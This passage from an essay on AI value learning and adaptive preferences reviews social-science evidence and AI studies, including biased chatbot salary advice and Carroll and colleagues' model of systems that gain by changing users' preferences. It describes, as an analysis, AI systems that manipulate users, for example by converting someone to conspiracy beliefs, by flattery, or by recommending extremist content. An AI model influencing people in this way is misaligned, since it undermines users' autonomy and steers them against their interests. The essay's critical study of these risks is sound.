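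However, Sen was writing about people who had little to begin with, and he says that in longstanding deprivation "the victims do not go on weeping all the time". The German study had to leave out anyone who was already poor when the survey first reached them, because it couldn't tell how long they had been poor. The people it followed had been better off before, and their real income fell by more than 40 per cent on average when they became poor. Few of them stayed poor for long. Of about 4,600 spells of poverty among women, fewer than 300 lasted five years. Clark and colleagues also looked separately at people whose fathers had more or less education, as a rough guide to how they grew up, and found the same pattern in each group. But growing up in Germany with a father who left school early is very different from the longstanding deprivation of Sen's landless laborer.

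The British figures offer Sen some support. Among people with the same income, those who had always lived on it were more satisfied than those whose income had fallen to that level. This fits the idea that people who have never had more expect less.

Clark and colleagues conclude that the supposed happy slaves are "not so happy after all". If so, the poor Germans are not good examples of people whose contentment hides their deprivation. But their wants may still have shrunk, since a man can give up hoping for a holiday and still be unhappy that he is poor.

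A learner can use this result to check what it infers from behavior. Suppose a shopping assistant records that a customer always picks the cheapest food, and infers that she likes it. If she rated her life at 7 before she lost her income and rates it at 5 now, the assistant has a reason to doubt its inference. The drop shows that something is wrong, which her shopping alone doesn't, though it doesn't show what she would rather buy.

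### What teenagers hope for

Aspirations are closer to wants than satisfaction is. Tania Burchardt's *Agency Goals, Adaptation and Capability Sets* (2009) uses the British study of people born in 1970 to compare what they hoped to do at 16 with their occupations at 26. Her measures of disadvantage include poor housing, money problems in the family, low achievement at school, and having an unemployed father or a parent from a lower social class.

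Young people with more of these disadvantages aimed lower in both education and work. Ten years later, those who had aimed lower were more likely to have achieved their aims. Judging people's lives by whether they reach their goals is therefore misleading, because it tends to favor those who aimed low. If one boy hopes to be a doctor and becomes a pharmacist, while another hopes for a warehouse job and gets it, a system that scores goals achieved will count the first as a failure and the second as a success. It will do so even if the second boy could have been a doctor but never considered it.

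Burchardt's finding that past deprivation influenced who stayed on at school is even closer to the data a value learner uses, because it concerns a choice. One of her regressions, covering 706 people, fits the data fairly well by the standards of survey research, with a pseudo R² (a rough measure of fit that can't exceed 1) of 0.44.

But the background data are coarse. Parents reported gross family income in bands, and the figures don't allow for family size, so a couple with one child looks as well off as a couple with five on the same pay. Two sixteen-year-olds who both qualified to stay in education may therefore have faced very different pressure to earn. Entry requirements also varied between schools and colleges, so some who seem to have had the choice may not have had it locally. *Agency Goals, Adaptation and Capability Sets* also acknowledges other reasons why someone from a lower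 social class might value not going to university, such as not wanting to become a stranger to his friends.

Even a well-measured aspiration mixes what people want with what they expect. A girl who says she will be a hairdresser may mean that she would like to be one, or that girls from her school usually become hairdressers. Disadvantaged people also don't always have low aspirations. The Longitudinal Study of Young People in England, which interviewed about 16,000 people from the age of 13 or 14, found many with high educational aspirations at every social level. If poorer teenagers with high aspirations still leave education, something else is probably stopping them. A learner that started by assuming poor children want less would be wrong about many of them.

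### When a woman runs the village council

All of these studies observe people in their existing circumstances. To learn whether circumstances cause people to want less, researchers need circumstances that change for reasons unrelated to what people want. One such change came in India in 1993, when a law reserved a share of the leading posts on village councils for women and officials assigned the reserved posts at random.

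Lori Beaman and colleagues (2012), in *Female Leadership Raises Aspirations and Educational Attainment for Girls*, collected 8,453 surveys from adolescents aged 11 to 15 and their parents in 495 villages in West Bengal. The surveys covered the education, work and age of marriage that they hoped for. In villages where a woman had led the council for two election cycles, the gap between hopes for boys and hopes for girls was 20 per cent smaller among parents and 32 per cent smaller among adolescents than in villages with no seats reserved for women. In the villages with female leaders, the gap between boys' and girls' schooling had also disappeared, and girls spent less time on housework.

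Suppose that 70 in 100 boys and 40 in 100 girls in an ordinary village hoped to finish secondary school. Closing 32 per cent of that gap would mean that about 10 more girls in every 100 hoped to finish once a woman ran the council. Without a woman in charge, a system that asked those 10 girls what they wanted would have recorded no interest in finishing school.

Beaman and colleagues found no change in the jobs available to young women and think the leaders served mainly as role models. Their study is the best evidence that stated hopes depend on what people see others like them doing, but it doesn't show that the girls had adapted in Elster's sense. They may never have thought of wanting more, as Sen says of many poor people, or they may have wanted more all along and only come to believe it was possible, as Baber would say. The girls' practical circumstances may have changed too. Earlier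 research in the same part of India found that women leaders spent more on drinking water, and a girl who doesn't have to fetch water has more time for school. The parents' hopes had also risen, and a fourteen-year-old's answer may partly repeat what she hears at home.

Other studies changed people's options. Robert Jensen (2012) sent recruiters for three years to randomly selected villages in northern India, to help young women find jobs in call centers and similar businesses that hardly anyone there had heard of. The women were less likely to marry or have children during that time, and more likely to work or study. They also said they wanted fewer children and wanted to work more steadily through their lives. But these new wants may have been a response to the job market, rather than earlier wants that hardship had suppressed.

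In some places people took up an opportunity so quickly that their wants probably hadn't shrunk much. The state of Bihar gave bicycles to girls who went on to secondary school. Karthik Muralidharan and Nishith Prakash (2017) compared these girls with boys and with the neighboring state of Jharkhand, and estimated that the program raised girls' enrollment at the right age by 32 per cent. A learner that inferred interest in schooling from the earlier enrollment figures would have underestimated it, because the distance to school was keeping some girls away. Enrollment is usually a family's decision, though, so parents may have been the ones who wanted more schooling all along. Some girls also stayed away despite the program, and adaptation remains a possible explanation for them.

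### Sour grapes in the laboratory

Psychologists have tried to produce the fox's change of mind in experiments. In a design that Jack Brehm introduced in 1956, people rate a set of objects, such as household appliances, then choose between two that they rated about equally, and rate everything again. Typically the chosen object's rating rises and the rejected one's falls. For half a century many psychologists read this as evidence that people change their preferences to fit their choices.

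Keith Chen and Jane Risen (2010) showed that the same pattern appears even when nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman really likes a toaster at 6 and a kettle at 4, but ratings are imprecise, and on the first round she gives both a 5. She then chooses the toaster because she likes it more. On the second round her ratings will on average be closer to the truth, 6 and 4, so the gap grows by 2 points although her feelings haven't changed. If she had liked the kettle more, she would have chosen it, and the gap would have widened in its favor. Her choice is evidence of a preference that the first ratings missed. Chen and Risen confirmed this with an experiment in which people rated the objects twice before choosing. The ratings still spread apart in favor of the object people later chose, though the choice could not have caused this because they had not yet made it.

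Researchers have since redesigned the experiment to remove the flaw, for example by having people choose blind, so that the choice can't reflect what they already liked. A 2021 meta-analysis by Hadar Enisman and colleagues found that, in the corrected studies, choosing changed preferences by about 0.4 standard deviations on average, a moderate effect. This is much weaker support for adaptation than it may appear, because the people in these experiments turned down something they could have had, while the fox and the girl whose village sent no girls to school had no such choice.

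Chen and Risen's point also applies outside the laboratory. Suppose researchers ask girls how much they like school, and a year later those who have left say they like it less than they did before. The researchers might conclude that leaving made the girls like school less. But some of those girls probably disliked school more than their first answer showed, and left for that reason. To show that being shut out of school changed what girls wanted, researchers would need to compare girls who stayed with girls who left for reasons unrelated to how much they liked it, such as their school closing.

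Hallgeir Sjåstad and colleagues (2020) tested something closer to the fable in *Greener Grass or Sour Grapes?* In six experiments with about 1,300 people in total, they gave participants a practice task and then told some of them, at random, that they had done badly. Those participants expected less happiness from doing well later than the other participants did. When they then got a high score, they were just as happy as the participants who had succeeded from the start.

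So failure lowered what people expected to feel, but not what they felt. If deprivation works the same way, the woman in the village would underestimate how glad she would be to have a certificate, and the surest way to correct her estimate would be to let her earn one. But the failure in these experiments lasted a few minutes and concerned a test that hardly mattered to anyone, whereas her exclusion lasted seventeen years. The experiments show that people can quickly and easily talk themselves out of valuing something, but not what happens when someone has done so for most of her life.

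### What a learner can use, and what is missing

The studies of Indian villages and British school leavers matter most for a machine that learns from choices, because they deal with what people pick or hope for. They suggest that people's choices will often change soon after an obstacle is removed, so a learner should expect restricted choice to be common. They also suggest that what people say they want depends partly on what they have seen people like themselves do, so a learner should treat low stated aspirations as provisional where such examples are missing. The satisfaction studies are better evidence for a system that uses ratings of well-being. They suggest that ratings will usually drop when people fall into poverty, but they leave open whether ratings would reveal lifelong deprivation.

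A learner needs to know how many of the people who refuse an option would want it if they had not been deprived, and none of this evidence provides that number. A more informative study would open an option step by step. It would be wrong for researchers to exclude women from a job, but if a program to open factories to women can reach only some villages at first, researchers could choose those villages at random and vary what each group of villages gets. The figures in this table are invented.

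| What changes in the village | Women who take the job after two years |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 in 100 |
| Employer and families stop penalizing women | 40 in 100 |
| The same, and women hear from others who took the job | 55 in 100 |
| All of this, and a paid trial month | 65 in 100 |

With these results, 30 women in 100 had been making a restricted choice and 15 had lacked information or confidence. Another 10 changed their minds after trying the job, and 35 still refused. Any women whose preferences had adapted would be in the last two groups, but so would women who had picked up a new taste and women who had never wanted factory work. Running the same trial month in places that never kept women out would help show how many women acquire the taste from the job.

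Researchers should also ask every woman in the study beforehand how satisfied she is, what she hopes for and how she would rank the job against her present work. They could then check which answers predicted who changed her mind. So far these measures have mostly come from separate studies of different people, so nobody knows how well one can substitute for another. If a single question identified most of the women who took the job after a trial, a learner could ask it in places where no one will run an experiment.

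## Does learning from behavior entrench disadvantage?

Suppose an assistant has learned from a woman's choices that she prefers sewing at home to a factory job. Even if it is right, it may prolong her disadvantage in two ways. It could freeze her wants by serving the ones she formed under deprivation so faithfully that nothing prompts her to want more. Or it could shape her wants, changing them until they match what it has to offer. Freezing only matters for people who have already adapted to deprivation, but shaping could happen to anyone.

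### Serving the estimate

A learner could infer that the woman values home work more than the job by 2.2, because she chose it on 90 days in 100. Suppose the assistant now has enough money either to improve home work by 0.5, perhaps by finding her better-paid sewing, or to improve the job by 1.5, perhaps by arranging childcare and a ride to the factory.

Comparing sets of options requires a measure of how good a set is for someone who doesn't always pick the same option. For a person who chooses by the softmax rule, economists use the natural logarithm of the sum of e^u over the options, where u is the value of each option to her. If one option is far better than the rest, the measure is close to that option's value. A small improvement to an option raises the measure by roughly the size of the improvement times the share of days she picks that option.

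If the job is worth 0 to her and home work 2.2, the values of e^u are 1 and 9, which sum to 10. Improving home work by 0.5 turns the 9 into 14.8 and the sum into 15.8, a gain of ln(15.8/10), or 0.46. Improving the job by 1.5 turns the 1 into 4.5 and the sum into 13.5, a gain of 0.30. The table also gives the gains according to the values she held before her family kept her from the factory, when the job was worth 1 more to her.

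| What the assistant improves | Gain by the learned estimate | Gain by her earlier values |
|---|---|---|
| Home work, by 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| The job, by 1.5 | 0.30 | 1.27 |

The assistant improves home work. By her earlier values, improving the job would have been worth nearly eight times as much.

The woman now works at home on 94 days in 100, as the assistant predicted, so nothing in its data suggests a mistake. Home work now leads by 2.7, which strengthens the case for improving it again, since that would gain 0.47 and improving the job would gain 0.20. After five such rounds she would go to the factory about one day in 100. If the assistant had improved the job instead, she would have gone on about 33 days in 100, and those days might have shown whether an old want was coming back.

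The assistant could avoid this without knowing whether she has adapted. By its own estimate, choosing the job is worse by only 0.16. If it thought there was more than about a 13 per cent chance that exclusion had made her want the job less, and used her earlier values in that case, improving the job would have the higher expected gain. But Bruckner would object to judging her interests by values she no longer holds if she endorses the ones she has now, and by her present values the assistant did the right thing.

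If she never adapted and her family would punish her for taking the job, improving home work is also the better choice while the punishment lasts. Ending the punishment would be worth 1.21, far more than either improvement, but an assistant that has mistaken the punishment for a preference won't look for ways to end it.

### When spending stood in for need

A well-known example of a deployed system that perpetuated a disadvantage comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a program that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. The program predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost and used that cost as a measure of need. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were considerably sicker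 than white patients with the same score. Correcting the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent.

This is strong evidence that a system can wrongly treat the effects of disadvantage as a fact about the people it serves, but it isn't evidence about what the patients wanted. Spending depends on what care patients can reach and afford, and on what doctors order, so a Black patient with low costs may have wanted treatment as much as anyone. The case resembles restricted choice more than adaptation. Correcting the system also depended on measures of health that didn't come from spending. A doctor can test a patient's blood pressure regardless of her past bills, but nobody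 has a similar test for what a woman would want if she had grown up in the next village.

### What chatbots advise women to ask for

Salary advice bears more directly on wants, because it reaches people while they are deciding what to ask for. Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four language models what starting salary a job applicant in Denver should request. The requests differed only in the few words applicants used to describe themselves, such as "female" or "Hispanic". The models often suggested substantially less for women than for men, and mostly less for refugees than for other migrants.

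Of 400 comparisons between two such descriptions, 111 (27.8 per cent) showed a significant difference, far more than chance would produce. But only 40 of the 400 compared women with men, and most of the rest compared ethnic groups. When the researchers combined the descriptions that had received the highest and lowest advice, a male Asian expatriate did significantly better than a female Hispanic refugee in 35 of 40 comparisons. Giving the models the same kinds of description before an exam barely changed their scores, so a company that tested its model only on exam questions would have missed the problem.

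*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports a much larger audit, with 86,000 queries. In the first study, applicants stated their gender and asked open questions modeled on those of real professionals. The models recommended $2,408 more on average for men. The second study tested four newer models and indicated gender only through a first name and pronouns. All four recommended more for men. The gap was smallest for Llama 3.3 70B, at $1,594, and largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at $15,915. Born and colleagues put more weight on the consistent direction of the gap than on any average, because its size varied so much.

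If an employer agreed to both requests and gave everyone raises of 3 per cent a year, the $2,408 gap would add up to about $115,000 over thirty years. Employers don't usually agree to whatever people ask, so this illustrates how a gap grows and is not an estimate of the harm.

The models also advised women and men to negotiate for different things. In answers to the open questions, 80 per cent of the mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 89 per cent of the mentions of client engagement were in advice to men. When the models ranked a fixed list of 25 terms, they gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and company shares and relocation help higher priority for men. Five hundred American adults separately rated how strongly each term suggests a breadwinner or a caregiver. The more a term suggested a caregiver, the higher the models tended to rank it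 for women relative to men (a correlation of −0.71, where −1 would be a perfect match).

None of the applicants had mentioned children or said what they wanted. One defense of the models is that women on average care more about flexible hours, so the advice is a reasonable guess. Born and colleagues reply that guessing from group averages is discrimination even when the averages are accurate, and that women's stated preferences partly reflect what workplaces and families expect of them. They cite research in which men's and women's stated preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike once the long-run cost in pay was clear. This fits Baber's view that many apparent differences in what people want come from missing information.

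The study shows how freezing could spread from one person to another. If women accepted lower pay for flexible hours because nobody offered them childcare, a model that learned this pattern would recommend the same trade-off to a woman who has childcare. Born and colleagues didn't measure whether women take the advice, and they couldn't tell whether the differences came from the text the models learned to predict, human ratings or something else in the models' design. The audit is therefore evidence that current assistants would push in the wrong direction, but not that learning from people's choices or ratings is the cause.

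### When the machine can change the person

Ordinary reward learning assumes that a person's rewards stay the same, so it can't represent shaping. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its model, a person's cognitive state, θ, includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, R_θ, and the machine's actions can change her state. She may therefore judge the same event differently depending on when she is asked.

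Carroll and colleagues' main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. Showing him one gives the system a reward of −100 but turns him into a believer, who gives 100 for each one after that. A system that adds up the rewards Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is more than zero. They argue that recommenders trained by trial and error to maximize clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the person's preferences at the time. They also prove a result for simple cases with two reward functions and a one-way change between them. In these cases, a system that plans far enough ahead will change the person if the changed person gives higher rewards on average.

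The assistant helping the woman who sews could have the same incentive. If praising home work made her value it 0.35 more, the measure of her options would rise by 0.32, slightly more than the 0.30 from improving the job by 1.5. Praise takes almost no effort, and it would leave her working conditions unchanged.

Carroll and colleagues show that one obvious remedy, judging everything by the wants she had when the system first learned them, can lock those wants in. If Bob is already a believer when the system learns his rewards, it will keep him one and try to win him back if he loses interest. Relearning his rewards every few months may not help, because he will ask for the same thing each time if he still believes. Relearning may not help the woman either, because her choices after each round of help confirmed the original estimate.

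Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ in whose judgment counts. The table applies them to the woman who sews.

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | What could go wrong for her |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Hers at each moment | The assistant gains by talking up home work |
| Final reward | Hers at the end | Any influence is acceptable if she approves of it afterwards |
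| Initial reward | Hers at the start | The assistant preserves the want that exclusion left her with |
| Natural shifts | The judgments she would have had without the assistant | If nothing else in the village changes, these are much the same |
| Constrained real-time reward | Hers at each moment, but the assistant may not alter how her wants develop | It can't offer help that might bring an old want back |
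| Myopic reward | Hers now, ignoring later effects | It can still flatter her but can't plan help that takes months to pay off |
| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designers choose | The designers may choose badly |
| Pareto objective | Every version of her, none of whom may do worse than if the assistant did nothing | A single objecting version can block all help |

They conclude that all eight either encourage influence people may not want or are too cautious, sometimes so cautious that doing nothing is the only acceptable policy. They assume that the machine already knows every reward function and how each one changes, so better data would not remove the trade-off.

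The cautious objectives raise an extra difficulty for deprived people because they compare the assistant's actions with what would happen if it did nothing. If the assistant does nothing, Bob usually goes on as he was, but a woman whose family kept her from the factory for years goes on with wants shaped by that exclusion. An objective that forbids the assistant to alter how her wants develop protects her from manipulation, but it also preserves the effects of the exclusion.

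The model's scores alone also don't distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose a paid trial month at the factory is worth −1 to her beforehand, because she would rather stay at home, and 4 afterwards. A phone game she would rather not install, but couldn't put down a month later, could have the same scores. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their examples, where changing the story but not the mathematics can make the influence seem welcome. To tell good influence from bad, a designer needs a view about which ways of changing someone are legitimate.

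### Feeds, beliefs and thumbs-up

Research on recommender systems offers some evidence of what happens when systems learn from behavior. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note that many platforms switched from using people's ratings to relying on their behavior, because ratings were worse at predicting what people would do next. They describe a loop in which a recommendation changes what someone watches, watching changes what she likes, and the system learns from the result. They also cite a 2020 study by Alfano and colleagues that found such systems will recommend extremist content to keep people engaged.

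A system's recommendations alone can't show that it changed what viewers want, because they might have found the same videos without it. Extremist content also isn't a good model of someone learning to want too little. Platforms' own figures don't settle the question either, because a rise in clicks could mean that a system has become better at predicting what people like, or that people have come to like what it shows them. Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, argue that research on recommenders justifies these systems as a way of satisfying preferences without a coherent account of how preferences, choices and welfare are related.

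Systems could also affect what people believe about their options. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) models a group of N agents, made up of people and AI systems, who update their beliefs about some fact partly by trusting one another. In the model, λ₁ is how much people trust the AI, and λ₂ is how much the AI trusts people. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the group can settle on a false belief. In simulations where this product was 0.9, beliefs converged on the truth, and where it was 1.1, they converged on something false in all 15 runs. Larger groups need less trust to reach the threshold. With 10,001 members, trust of 0.01 in each direction is enough to reach it.

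Suppose the women in a village ask an assistant whether a certificate class leads to a job, and the assistant bases its answer partly on what women in the village have told it. If most of them think it doesn't, the assistant could repeat their doubts to each woman as if they were independent advice. She would then turn down the class because of a false belief, not because her wants had changed. The model doesn't show that her wants would change too, but Sen's remark that feasibility affects what people dare to desire suggests that they might.

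*Who's in Charge?*, by researchers from Anthropic and two other institutions, provides the largest body of evidence from real use, an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's own value judgments or leave the user's important decisions to Claude. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. When moderate cases are included, about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least one of these risks, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

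In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. Users who asked "what should I say" and received a complete script tended to accept it, and a few later regretted sending a message, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers also found that a model trained to predict which replies people prefer, and meant to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones, sometimes scored the riskier reply higher. A company that trains on such judgments may reward its assistant for making users' decisions for them.

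This is the best evidence that ratings can favor the wrong kind of help, but it has several limits. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. A language model did the classifying, and the researchers report that over 95 per cent of its labels came within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. They also acknowledge that people may simply like to defer. Most importantly for adaptation, they looked at single conversations, so they couldn't see whether anyone's wants had changed. They found that users in distress, or with little support, were more often in risky conversations, but distress isn't the same as long deprivation, and many deprived people are not in crisis.

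### Could the same systems raise people's expectations?

Training on a vast range of writing gives a model examples of women who run factories, even if few of them live near the user. If a woman tells it that school isn't for people like her, it could reply with examples of women who thought the same and were glad they went. If her neighbors all left school at eleven, this may be the first time she has heard the idea questioned. The evidence from West Bengal, where girls' hopes rose after women had led their village councils, gives some reason to think examples matter.

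The salary audits suggest that broad training data isn't enough, since all the models were trained on text about well-paid women. Sorokovikova and colleagues also asked the models whether a user's answer to an exam question was correct. Where the results differed significantly by the user's gender, the models were more likely to call a woman's answer correct, even when it was wrong. The researchers suggest that models may be more agreeable towards groups that people often stereotype. The same tendency may make an assistant less likely to tell a woman that her salary request is too low.

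But the audits compare the advice women get with the advice men get, and biased advice could still raise a woman's expectations. Suppose that, without advice, a man would ask for $110,000 and an equally qualified woman for $100,000. An assistant advises him to ask for $120,000 and her to ask for $115,000. An audit would correctly find that the assistant favors men. If both employers agreed, she would still be $15,000 better off, and the gap between them would have halved. To know whether assistants raise or lower women's requests, researchers would have to ask women what salary they would request before showing them the advice.

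Born and colleagues point out that developers could design an assistant to counteract stereotyped priorities, though they didn't test one. An easy first test would be to repeat the audit with applicants who state a low expectation, for example that they would be happy with $70,000 for a job that usually pays $110,000. Researchers could count how often each model questions the figure and compare the rates for women and men. This would show whether models challenge a low expectation, but not whether real people would listen.

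### Updating a system as values change

Developers can also address the worry about freezing by updating their systems. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a way to do this that needs little new data. Developers first learn a small set of basic reward functions from many people's comparisons. Each person's reward is a weighted mix of these functions, so with ten basic functions, a new person can be described by ten weights. According to earlier work, as few as ten comparisons may be enough to estimate them. A "jury" of these personal reward models ranks the AI's possible answers, and a voting rule picks the winner. When values change, developers recruit new people, keep the basic functions and estimate only the new weights.

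Freedman tried this with simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries. She modeled three quarters of the sixteenth-century group as traditionalists, who on average gave equality a strongly negative weight, and the rest as reformists, who gave it a mildly negative one. She modeled 70 per cent of the twenty-first-century group as progressives, who gave equality a strongly positive weight. She reports that the choice of jurors and voting rule can substantially affect which answer wins.

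Freedman makes clear that the method addresses a system that falls behind people whose values have already changed. It would do less for someone whose wants the system keeps from changing. If the assistant keeps improving home work, the next round of comparisons will come from women who have worked at home for even longer. The new participants would also answer a selection of the original questions, so if nobody thought to ask about factory work the first time, the update would leave it out too. Choosing jurors from places that never kept women out of factories would bring in other views, but the designers would have to suspect a problem before looking for them.

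In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) want developers to govern how their systems influence people's preferences. They argue that people form preferences partly by using tools and answering questions, so even asking someone what she wants can change it. They describe alignment as steering how preferences develop, so that changes rest on accurate beliefs, avoid manipulation, win people's endorsement on reflection and leave them with more power to act. They also point to feminist work on how unequal power shapes what people want from work and care. But the aims they set for alignment can conflict for a woman whose preferences have adapted to disadvantage. She may endorse her present wants on reflection, while gaining more power to act would mean working at the factory, which she doesn't want.

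Franklin and colleagues suggest asking people how they would be willing to have their preferences changed. The woman might be glad to hear about the factory from a neighbor who works there, but object to an assistant that brought it up every morning. Her answer could help us distinguish the trial month from the phone game, which we can't do using the numbers in Carroll and colleagues' model. Her answer may also have adapted less to her circumstances than her view of the job has, because it concerns how others should be allowed to treat her. But a girl brought up to distrust outsiders might refuse anything they suggested.

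### An experiment that would decide it

To find out whether a system that learns from behavior entrenches disadvantage, researchers would have to compare people who use it with similar people who don't, then give everyone the same chance to choose something better. They could work in a region where factories have just begun to hire women, with some villages that used to keep women from such jobs and some that never did. They would randomly assign whole villages, rather than individual women, to three groups, because neighbors in different groups would talk to each other and make the groups' results harder to compare.

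The first group of women would have no assistant. The second would have an assistant that learned from their choices and improved whatever they chose most, as in the home-work example. The third would have the same kind of assistant, but it would spend a fixed part of its budget on helping each woman try the option she seldom picked. After two years the researchers would withdraw the assistants and offer every woman the same paid trial month at the factory, with childcare and without penalties. The figures below are invented and are for the number of women in every 100 who are still at the factory six months after the trial.

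| | Villages that kept women out | Villages that never did |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 60 |
| Assistant that follows choices | 30 | 62 |
| Assistant that also helps women try the other option | 50 | 62 |

These results would mean that the assistant that followed choices made the disadvantage last longer, since 10 fewer women in 100 took the job than in villages without an assistant. It would have kept women's existing wants in place rather than shaping new ones, because it had no such effect where women had never been kept out. If fewer women had taken the job in both columns, the assistant would probably have been steering them towards the work it could best support. If it had made no difference in the first column, it might still have served wants narrowed by disadvantage, but it wouldn't have prolonged them.

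The third row would test whether a modest design change is enough to prevent the harm. The researchers should also ask the women to rate their assistants each month. If the assistant that followed choices got the best ratings but the fewest women took the job after using it, companies could not rely on ratings to detect the harm.

The trial would need about 350 women in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 40 and 30 per cent, if researchers could assign women individually. Assigning whole villages would require considerably more. A company that already runs an assistant could answer part of the question for less by giving a random share of its users a version that doesn't learn from their past choices and, a year later, comparing what the two groups apply for. This experiment would leave out women who have no phone or whose husbands keep it.
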